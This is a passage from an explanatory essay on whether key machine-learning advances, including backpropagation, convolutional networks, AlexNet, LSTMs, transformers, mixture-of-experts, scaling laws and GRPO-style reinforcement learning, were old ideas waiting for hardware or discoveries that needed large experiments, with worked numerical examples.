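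But the test provides little evidence about where new ideas come from. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component absent from the published literature. All the human submissions likewise tuned, combined or modified known methods. Judgement also seems to depend on good feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by at least half, but the drops were not statistically significant with so few problems.

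*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending at four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' labour and research compute can replace each other. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses 2^σ times as much compute per employee. More labour can make up for scarce compute if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, extra researchers soon lack the compute to run experiments.

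Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of compute would lead companies to use about six times as much of it per employee. But as models grow, realistic experiments also get bigger and more expensive. They therefore made a second estimate that counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and found a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

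The data can't show which of these answers is right, because they include only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it treats the number of large experiments as constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats experimental compute as a separate input that could slow algorithmic improvement.

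A shortage of compute can also prompt good ideas. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories with less compute may come up with better ideas than those with more, partly because they have more reason to try risky methods that save compute. One example it gives is GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, which needs fewer resources than the standard algorithm. But Epoch AI also notes that testing whether an idea scales often takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek needed its larger models to test this.

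### Could theory or small trials have been enough?

Researchers might have found the better starting weights through theory. During training, an error signal passes backwards through the network, and each layer can shrink it. If every layer halves it, the signal is about a millionth of its original size after 20 layers, and the early layers barely learn. Someone could have worked out on paper that the starting weights should keep the signal roughly constant. Gwern is more pessimistic about the field as a whole, and thinks people aren't clever enough to invent everything a working system needs without painful trial and error.

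We can test how far reasoning can replace trials by asking for predictions of experiments' results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same projects, and asked them to predict the scores. The models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that each score will equal the last one and the best that random variation allows. The models could draw on decades of published findings, so researchers in 1990 would probably have had to run more of the experiments.

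The case that small trials could have led to the discovery is stronger. DeepSeek's researchers got reinforcement learning to work on a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on AIME against 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists successes on models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The smallest had already been trained on R1's answers, so it depended on the large model, but others started from ordinary 7-billion-weight models. It now looks as though a modest laboratory could have made the discovery before R1, but it would have had to choose the right small model and keep going after the kind of failures DeepSeek saw.

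Karpathy's 20 improvements also carried over to a somewhat larger model and cut its training time by 11%. He expects the leading laboratories to tune small models and then test the most promising changes at increasing scales. This should work for many changes, though not for methods whose ranking changes at scales beyond the largest trial. Ilya Sutskever has argued that the field's breakthroughs needed relatively little compute, but measurements of the compute used to develop an innovation can test this only if they include the failed runs.

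Whether a trial is small also depends on the machine. Karpathy's agent completed an experiment about every four minutes. If training took up nearly all of that time, its 700 experiments would have taken five and a half years on hardware a thousand times slower.

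## Did image recognition wait for hardware?

The usual example of an old method that waited for hardware is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and were marked wrong if the correct category was not among their five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Over the next year or two, much of the computer-vision field switched to neural networks.

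AlexNet was an existing kind of network. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* finds few differences in layout between it and the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting. The main difference was size. A LeCun network from 1998 had 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had 60 million. Whether the older method had only been waiting for hardware depends on what else had changed.

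### Backpropagation

To train a network, a program must find out which way to adjust each weight. It could change one weight at a time, run the network again and see whether the error grows, but with 60 million weights it would need 60 million extra runs for each round of adjustments. Backpropagation finds the direction for every weight with one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

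Suppose a network has an input of 2 and two weights in a row, 0.5 and 3. The middle value is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 3 × 1 = 3. If the right answer is 2, the output is too high by 1. The error, defined as half the square of that difference, is 0.5. The backward pass starts at the output, where the error grows at a rate of 1 as the output rises. The second weight multiplies a middle value of 1, so the error grows at a rate of 1 × 1 = 1 as that weight rises. The rate is 1 × 3 = 3 for the middle value and 3 × 2 = 6 for the first weight. Subtracting a hundredth of each weight's rate from that weight gives 0.44 and 2.99. The output is now 2.63, and the error has fallen to 0.20.

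The program saves computation by reusing the 3. In a larger network, thousands of weights might feed into that middle value, and the program would use the same 3 for all of them.

Many people discovered reverse-mode differentiation independently. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) traces it to chemical engineers in the 1960s and to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, in 1970. Linnainmaa wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. He didn't promote the method as an efficient way to compute rates of change, and he didn't publish any of the results in English until 1976, and then only some of them. He heard little about the method until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Paul Werbos analysed it in 1982 with neural networks in mind, and Griewank rediscovered it in 1987.

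*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation popular. In one test, a network was trained to detect whether a row of six on-off values was symmetrical. The network had 17 adjustable numbers and went through all 64 possible rows 1,425 times, or roughly nine million arithmetic operations. A machine doing only 10,000 operations a second would have finished in about a quarter of an hour. So hardware probably doesn't explain why sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's idea and this demonstration. Several people who had the formula were working on other problems.

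The 1986 paper also contains two refinements that AlexNet used: momentum, which carries part of the previous adjustment over into the next, and weight decay.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network checks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 is bright, and a detector has the weights −1 and +1. The program places the detector over each neighbouring pair, multiplies each pixel by the matching weight and adds the results, which gives 0, 1, 0, −1. The 1 marks where the row turns bright and the −1 marks where it turns dark. If the bright patch moves along the row, the marks move with it.

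Real detectors cover small squares, and a network has many of them. Other layers combine results from neighbouring positions, so the exact place of an edge matters less. Later detectors respond to arrangements of the features that earlier ones detected.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) described a network with this layout and simulated it on a computer. Layers of detectors alternated with layers of cells that were less sensitive to position, and every detector of one kind had the same weights. The program trained the network by strengthening the connections of the cells that responded most strongly to each pattern, without using backpropagation or labels.

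LeCun, who then spelled his name Le Cun, combined the two. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a convolutional network trained on digits, most of them from postal codes on real American mail. The network's first layer slid four detectors, each five pixels square, across the image. Each detector used the same weights at every position, so the layer's 59,904 connections needed only 104 different weights. The whole network had 98,442 connections and 2,578 weights. Training took 30 passes through 9,840 digits, or about three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misread 3.4% of new digits, about half of them because an earlier program had separated the digits incorrectly.

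Even this layout came partly from trials. Le Cun and colleagues started with a network that had four times as many free weights, then removed most of them with a pruning technique.

Convolutional networks were used commercially during those 23 years. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. On the machines of the time, the method worked well enough for small, tidy images, but according to Understanding AI, it worked badly when LeCun and others tried larger and more complex ones. So if anything was waiting for hardware, it was the use of these networks on ordinary photographs.

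### How far the old hardware fell short

*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, puts AlexNet's training compute at about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The same kind of estimate gives about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the 1989 digit network, so AlexNet used nearly four million times as much.

Le Cun and colleagues ran their finished network on a signal-processing chip that could do at most 25 million operations a second. At that speed, one chip would have needed about 820 years to train AlexNet. A thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would have taken about ten months. The 2012 method therefore would not have worked on the old hardware, though later methods reach the same accuracy with far less compute.

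People underestimated this gap at the time. Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training one neural network with many processors, and recalls in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) being convinced that 64 processors would let neural networks do more interesting things. Dean now thinks the field needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and that machines that powerful arrived around 2008.

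### What happened between 1989 and 2012

Researchers took a long detour after the 1989 network rather than simply running it on a faster chip. Backpropagation had worked poorly on networks with many layers, because the error signal shrinks as it travels back through the layers. Many researchers concluded that nobody could train such networks from random starting weights.

From 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and others got around the problem with unsupervised pretraining. In the layer-by-layer form, the bottom layer is first trained to represent the images without labels, then the next layer is trained on the output of the first, and so on. Backpropagation starts only once every layer has reasonable weights. This revived interest in deep networks, and for a few years pretraining seemed to be the invention they had been missing.

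In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained large networks on GPUs with ordinary backpropagation. They also distorted the training digits slightly to create more examples. The networks achieved a record error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without pretraining or convolution. The researchers wrote that training such big networks on CPUs was next to impossible.

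In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Jürgen Schmidhuber says that computing power was the main reason for the 2010 result. He was one of the researchers who obtained it and has a stake in arguments over who deserves credit for deep learning. But Hinton, who had more reason than most to defend pretraining, came to a similar view. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of the AlexNet paper with a new introduction, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say that researchers had been wrong to think random starting weights made deep learning too difficult, and that the networks had lacked labelled data and computation.

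The 2010 result is good evidence for shelving, since an old method worked once the machine was fast enough. But it also came from an experiment that was impractical on earlier machines, and it corrected a mistaken belief that had sent people looking for new algorithms. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), each network needed more than 10¹⁵ weight updates. The GPU made at most 7.5 billion a second, so training took at least a day and a half. CPUs were more than 50 times slower, so the same run would have taken eleven weeks or more.

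Better starting weights, which the forum commenter in the previous section credited with making deep networks trainable, seem to have mattered less for AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew the weights in every layer from the same narrow bell curve, a method almost as simple as the small random weights of 1986. They did set one number in many units, the bias, to 1 instead of 0, which sped up early training.

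### Taking AlexNet apart

AlexNet had eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional, and about 650,000 units. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million photographs, going through the set about 90 times. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with three gigabytes of memory each.

The famous 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, not from that network alone. Two of the seven had first trained on all 15 million labelled images in the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points better than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

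The paper lists the new or unusual features of its network in estimated order of importance, with rectified linear units first. A rectified linear unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output of older kinds of unit levels off when their input is large, so little of the error signal gets back through them. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with older units. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks with the older units.

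Fukushima published a network that used the formula in 1969 and used it again in his 1980 detectors, although Krizhevsky and colleagues took it from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. The newer finding was that it helps in training deep networks by backpropagation. The test that showed the sixfold gain used a small network, so someone could probably have run a similar test many years earlier. The delay seems to have had less to do with hardware than with nobody noticing the formula's usefulness, though people who could only train small networks had less reason to care about speed.

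Dropout was a new idea, which Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues first described in 2012. For every training example, the program switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half. A unit then can't depend on any particular other unit being active, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training images. Without dropout, AlexNet memorised too much. Somebody might have thought of such a simple technique in 1989, but it roughly doubled the number of training steps, and Le Cun and colleagues had dealt with memorisation by keeping the number of weights small.

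Other additions helped less. Making neighbouring detectors compete cut the error rate by 1.2 points, and overlapping the position-blurring regions cut it by 0.3. Random crops and mirror images of the photographs multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the resulting examples were very similar. Without these extra examples, the team would have had to use a much smaller network. Artificially enlarging the training set was already a familiar technique, and Krizhevsky and colleagues cite work on it from 2003.

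The GPU code built on earlier work too. Dean mentions a neural-network program from 2004 that ran nearly 20 times faster on a GPU, and another from 2008 with speedups of up to 72.6 times. Between the two, Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that made its graphics chips much easier to use for other calculations. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare how they arranged their network across two cards to a design by Cireşan's group. Their own contribution was a very fast convolution program and a scheme in which the two cards exchanged data only at certain layers.

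A laboratory without GPUs could perhaps have trained the final version of AlexNet, but it would have struggled to run enough experiments to find that design. Going by the peak speeds in Dive into Deep Learning, the two GPUs together were about 16 times as fast as a good CPU of the time, so a CPU could have trained AlexNet in around three months. Understanding AI puts the advantage at hundreds of times, in which case training would have taken years. Even on the lower estimate, ten trial runs would have taken more than two years instead of two months, and the AlexNet paper reports many variations, including networks with one layer removed.

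### Data or compute?

Fei-Fei Li had already made a collection of 9,000 images when she began building ImageNet in 2007. Researchers usually worked with tens of thousands at most, but Li wanted millions. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that students would need more than 18 years to choose and label them. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, with three people checking each of the 14 million pictures. Building such a dataset therefore also had to wait, mainly for the web and a cheap way to hire thousands of people.

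Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built ImageNet, and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea much too far. This doesn't fit the suggestion that people assemble a dataset only when a task seems almost solvable.

Still, the data alone brought little progress. Entrants had the same photographs in 2010 and 2011, and both years' winners used older methods that made only small gains. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for the algorithms of the day.

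Compute alone would probably not have been enough either. Each label picks one category out of 1,000, which is about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels supply 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. With so few bits, the network already needed dropout and altered copies of the photographs to keep it from memorising them. The labels in Li's earlier collection would have supplied about 200 times less information.

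Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" in 2017. In their original AlexNet paper, they gave compute at least as much weight, writing that GPU memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size and that the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". These statements are consistent if the network needed both data and compute, and both became available at about the same time. Data and compute are also hard to separate completely. At the resolution AlexNet used, the ImageNet contest's training photographs take up about 236 gigabytes uncompressed, so a laboratory in 1989 could hardly have stored them.

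The timing suggests that the core method was ready. Convolution and backpropagation had been used together since 1989, and AlexNet came only about three years after ImageNet's release. If researchers had still needed to find the basic design, it would probably have taken longer.

### A verdict for each component

| Component | First published | Shown to work before AlexNet? | New in AlexNet | Verdict |
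|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1980; with backpropagation, 1989 | Yes, on digits and cheques | Much larger network, applied to photographs | Shelved, as far as photographs are concerned |
| Backpropagation | 1970; popular from 1986 | Yes | Little | Shelved for large networks, but its first delay had other causes |
| Rectified linear units | 1969; revived in 2010 | Yes, in other networks | Measured speedup in convolutional networks | Old formula whose value came out in experiments |
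| Dropout | 2012 | Only just | Use in a very large network | New method |
| GPU code | 2004 | Yes, including record digit results in 2010 | Faster convolution, split across two cards | Engineering that needed the new hardware |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Yes, but with small gains | First deep network entered in the contest | Waited for the web and cheap labelling |

The first and last of the four tests are hard to apply to AlexNet as a whole, because someone had already written down its central method but not dropout, and nobody has published a count of the failed runs. The most informative test would be to run the old method unchanged on new hardware. Only work on digits has come close to that, and the plain networks of Cireşan and colleagues came closest. Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, retrained LeCun's first 1989 network in about 90 seconds on a laptop, but that network was far too small for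 photographs.

The AlexNet paper allows a rough guess at how well a network would have classified photographs without the newer ideas. If the gains from the two smaller changes to the layout add up, a single network without them would have had an error rate of about 20%, still well below the runner-up's 26.2%. The paper gives no final score for a network without rectified units or dropout. Older units might have made training six times slower, so it would have taken about a month on the same two cards, or half that if leaving out dropout halved the number of steps. A determined team could have waited that long. Without dropout, it would have been harder to stop the network memorising its training photographs, and the team would probably have had to settle for a smaller network or wait for more photographs.

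## Which advances in language models were old ideas, and which came out of experiments?

AlexNet's central method was 23 years old when the network won the ImageNet contest. The methods behind language models are more mixed in age. Some date from the 1990s, and others were only a few years old when they succeeded. One of the most useful advances was a set of measurements that developers used to work out how large a model to train.

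### LSTM networks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Until 2017, the best language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. During training, backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through all those steps, and the signal can fade, as it does in a network with many layers. The network then can't learn that a word depends on another word 100 places earlier. The signal can also grow. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, it is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and training becomes unstable.

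Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, called long short-term memory (LSTM). Each LSTM unit has a memory cell, which it updates by addition:

new memory = old memory + input gate × candidate

The candidate is the new information, and the input gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it is stored. Because the old memory carries over unchanged, the error signal can travel back through the cell without shrinking. An output gate controls how much the memory affects the rest of the network. According to *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), LSTM networks could link events more than 1,000 steps apart.

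In 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate to the LSTM, which multiplies the cell's old memory by a number between 0 and 1 to clear information that is no longer useful. Most later systems used this version. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) dates the wide adoption of LSTMs to the 2010s and credits better hardware and training techniques.

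The models of that period were far too large for a computer from 1997. According to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), the best previously published results on a collection of 829 million words came from LSTM models with up to 151 million weights. Larger versions did much better than smaller ones. Ten passes through the text took 59 hours on 32 GPUs, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the reported speed, which is about eleven times AlexNet's training compute.

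LSTM is therefore a good example of a shelved algorithm. Its central mechanism was published almost twenty years before LSTMs dominated the field, and the main missing part followed within three years of that publication. It is less clear whether the exact 1997 version would do well on current hardware. *xLSTM* (2024) reports that LSTMs with billions of weights compare well with newer designs, but these LSTMs had modified gates and a modified memory structure.

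### Attention and the transformer

Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network to encode a sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers and another to write the translation from that list. This worked poorly for long sentences. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which let the second network use every word of the original and give more weight to the relevant ones.

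In the form of attention that current models use, the network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a word, it compares that word's query with every word's key by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, which gives each word a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The network uses these shares to take a weighted average of the values. For example, if three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and if their values are 10, 20 and 30, the weighted average is about 14.2.

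In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query. They divide by √d because longer queries and keys produce larger scores. If a query and a key each have 64 independent entries of typical size 1, their score is typically around 8. If one of two words scores 8 and the other 0, the first gets a 99.97% share. Small adjustments to the network's weights then barely change the output, so the network hardly learns. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier researchers found that attention without the division did worse than a slower kind of attention when queries and keys were long.

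Most systems combined attention with a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part and called their model the transformer. It had six layers for reading the original sentence and six for writing the translation. Each layer performed attention eight times in parallel, then passed the result through a small ordinary network. Attention does not account for word order, so they added numbers to mark each word's position.

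The transformer suits GPUs because it can process all the tokens in a training sentence at once. A recurrent network can't start on the fiftieth token until it has finished the forty-ninth, which leaves much of a GPU idle. For a sentence of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, a recurrent layer needs on the order of n × d² operations in n consecutive steps. An attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations, but the number of consecutive steps doesn't grow with the length of the sentence. With 50 tokens and 512 numbers each, that is about 13 million operations in 50 steps for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million operations for attention. At 5,000 tokens, attention would need about ten times as many operations as the recurrent layer, though it could still do them in parallel. This parallelism helps mainly in training, because a transformer still writes its output one token at a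 time.

The smaller of the two main transformer models trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs and scored higher on English-to-German translation than any earlier system in the comparison. Vaswani and colleagues put its training compute at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about five times AlexNet's. The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet might therefore have trained this transformer in about a month, if it had fitted in their memory and run as efficiently. The signal-processing chip that ran the 1989 digit network would have needed more than 4,000 years. Hardware rules out a transformer of this size in 1989, but it doesn't explain the delay from 2012 to 2017.

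One explanation is that some parts were missing. Attention for translation dates from 2014, and residual connections, which the transformer also needs, came back into use in 2015. The other is the number of trials it took. A note on contributions credits Niki Parmar with having "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". At a month per run, a laboratory with AlexNet's two cards could have tested about twelve variants of the smaller model in a year, while the eight GPUs of 2017 could test two a day. Some of those tests only showed that a choice didn't matter. For instance, fixed and learned position numbers gave nearly identical results, but nobody could have been sure of that without trying both.

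The transformer is better described as an idea found through experiments that compute made possible than as an old idea waiting for hardware, because no earlier paper contained the whole design. GPUs also influenced the idea. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to remove the sequential steps that prevented parallel computation, and they would have had much less reason to do so on a machine that did one operation at a time.

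### Mixture-of-experts

The first mixture-of-experts paper is much older. In the 1991 design by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton, a gating network sets how much each expert contributes, and the output is the sum of the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share. The gating formula that Jordan and Jacobs used in 1994 gives every expert a share above zero, so a computer has to run them all, and doubling the number of experts doubles the work.

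Current language models use mixture-of-experts to avoid that extra work, which is possible only if most shares are exactly zero. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues placed mixtures inside a deeper network and suggested that some experts could stay idle. Shazeer and colleagues put this into practice in 2017 with a gating network that scores the experts for each token, adds random noise, keeps the few highest scores and sets the other shares to zero. They placed the mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers.

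This was hard to run efficiently. A GPU works best when it applies the same weights to many examples at once, but if 1,024 examples each go to 4 of 256 experts, the average expert receives only 16. Shazeer and colleagues spread the experts over many GPUs, kept a single copy of each, and sent it the relevant examples from all the machines. With 32 GPUs each processing 1,024 examples, the average expert would receive 512. But the examples then have to travel between machines, and a GPU may be able to do thousands of operations in the time it takes to send one number. The researchers therefore made each expert large enough to do a lot of arithmetic on each example it received.

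Experiments also showed that the gating network tended to keep choosing the same few experts. Those experts got more training and improved, so the network sent them even more examples. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use and compared six settings. Without a penalty, the busiest expert had almost 18 times the average load and the model's perplexity was 39.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. All five settings with a penalty lowered perplexity to 35.6 or 35.7. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered, so this part of the search was short. Eigen's group had already seen the same problem in much smaller networks, which suggests that finding it didn't require a large machine.

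The benefits depended on scale. With computation per token held roughly constant, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than a comparable model without the large expert layer. On a 100-billion-word dataset, adding experts improved results up to 65,536 experts, but a model with 131,072 did worse. Earlier work on this kind of selective computation had used datasets of at most 600,000 images, and Shazeer and colleagues doubt that so few labels could train a model with millions of weights, let alone billions. Mixture-of-experts may therefore have needed large datasets too.

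DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, came out in December 2024 with 671 billion weights. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so running every weight would take roughly 18 times as much computation. It combines the experts with a transformer instead of LSTMs, and balances their load without the extra penalty. Someone who ran the 1991 design unchanged on DeepSeek's GPUs would save none of that computation. The 1991 paper supplied the idea of gated experts, but what makes the idea valuable today came from later engineering and trials on GPU clusters.

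### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or compute. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in one of these cuts the error by the same percentage. Developers can fit a scaling law to small training runs and use it to plan a large run they can afford only once.

Since the early 1990s, theorists had predicted that error would fall as a power law in the number of training examples, m, with many calculations putting it in proportion to m^−0.5 or m^−1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on portions of each dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time, and searched for the best model size for each portion. The work used about 50 years of GPU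 time.

The errors did follow power laws, but the exponents usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of −0.5, but about 225 times as much with −0.128, the exponent for translation. Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the error without changing the exponent, and that the model size needed to fit a dataset grew more slowly than the dataset.

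In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues then measured how language models improve with size, data and compute. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. They concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of compute was to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and stop well before it stopped improving. In their formula, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text.

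GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that models this large had seen too little text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

They estimated the best balance in three ways. One was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of different sizes with each. A model that is too small can't represent enough, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen much text, so the lowest error lies somewhere between. Another was to fit all the results to a formula:

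error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and E is the error that no model could remove. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the other constants from the data. Training takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, so with C fixed, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. At the best balance, the reduction in error from the larger model cancels the increase from the smaller amount of text, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

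The three estimates of the exponent relating the best model size to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and was a quarter of the size, but did better on a wide range of tests.

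Hoffmann and colleagues attribute Kaplan and colleagues' different answer to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is. Developers normally reduce it gradually so that the model settles towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, designed for about 130 billion tokens. After 20 billion tokens, the learning rate was still high, so a model's error was worse than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This distorted their comparison of long and short training. Kaplan and colleagues also used mostly small models, many with fewer than 100 million weights, and the best model size doesn't follow quite the same straight trend at larger scales.

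Later researchers found another cause. When Kaplan and colleagues counted a model's weights, they left some out, including the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. That table is a negligible part of a huge model but a large part of a small one. With 50,000 possible tokens and 512 numbers for each, it has 25.6 million entries. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the bias mainly to this way of counting, combined with the small size of the models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports nearly reproducing Kaplan's result by copying the learning-rate schedule and leaving similar weights out of the count.

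Scaling laws are the clearest case of a result that only experiments could give. The theory available in 2017 predicted the right type of curve but the wrong exponents, so a developer who relied on it would have badly underestimated the data needed. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it "remains unclear" why language models' errors follow a power law. The experiments also needed modern hardware. A single run at the largest of Hoffmann's nine compute budgets, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have taken AlexNet's two GPUs about 70 years.

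But a more careful analysis of small runs might also have come closer to the right answer, if the learning-rate schedule and the way of counting weights caused much of Kaplan's error. Researchers only had strong reason to look for those flaws after the larger runs gave a different result. The rule also matters less to developers now, who often train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla balance suggests because smaller models are cheaper to run.

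### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes several answers to a question and a program checks them. Training makes the steps in correct answers more likely and the steps in wrong ones less likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this family of methods, called policy gradients, to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Developers had used one of these methods to train chatbots on people's preferences before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, came out in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 and its training method in January 2025.

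DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. These numbers determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network of similar size to estimate how good each answer is likely to be, and GRPO saves the memory and computation that network would need.

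DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rewards for correct answers and the right format. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to twice that later. No computer in 1992 could have generated nearly that much text. But the result probably didn't depend on GRPO. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and Reinforce++, which descends from Williams's method, and found only minor differences in performance.

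The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If it answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, which was R1-Zero's average on the AIME mathematics competition before this training, there is a 93% chance of at least one correct answer in 16. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is only 1.6%. Go programs have learned from scratch by playing against themselves, but a language model with random weights would practically never write a correct solution, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

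DeepSeek's experience fits this, since its researchers failed with two smaller models before succeeding with three larger ones. They believe the underlying model had seen so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened. They also found that some of the pages it was trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from stronger systems. But they also got the method to work on a specialised mathematics model that was released before o1 and so couldn't have learned from o1's reasoning.

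Yue and colleagues go further and argue that current reinforcement learning adds no fundamentally new reasoning ability. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-weight model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more before reinforcement learning than after it. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the working for the hardest primary-school problems that the models solved. The original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly describes 29 problems that a small model solved only after this training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts.

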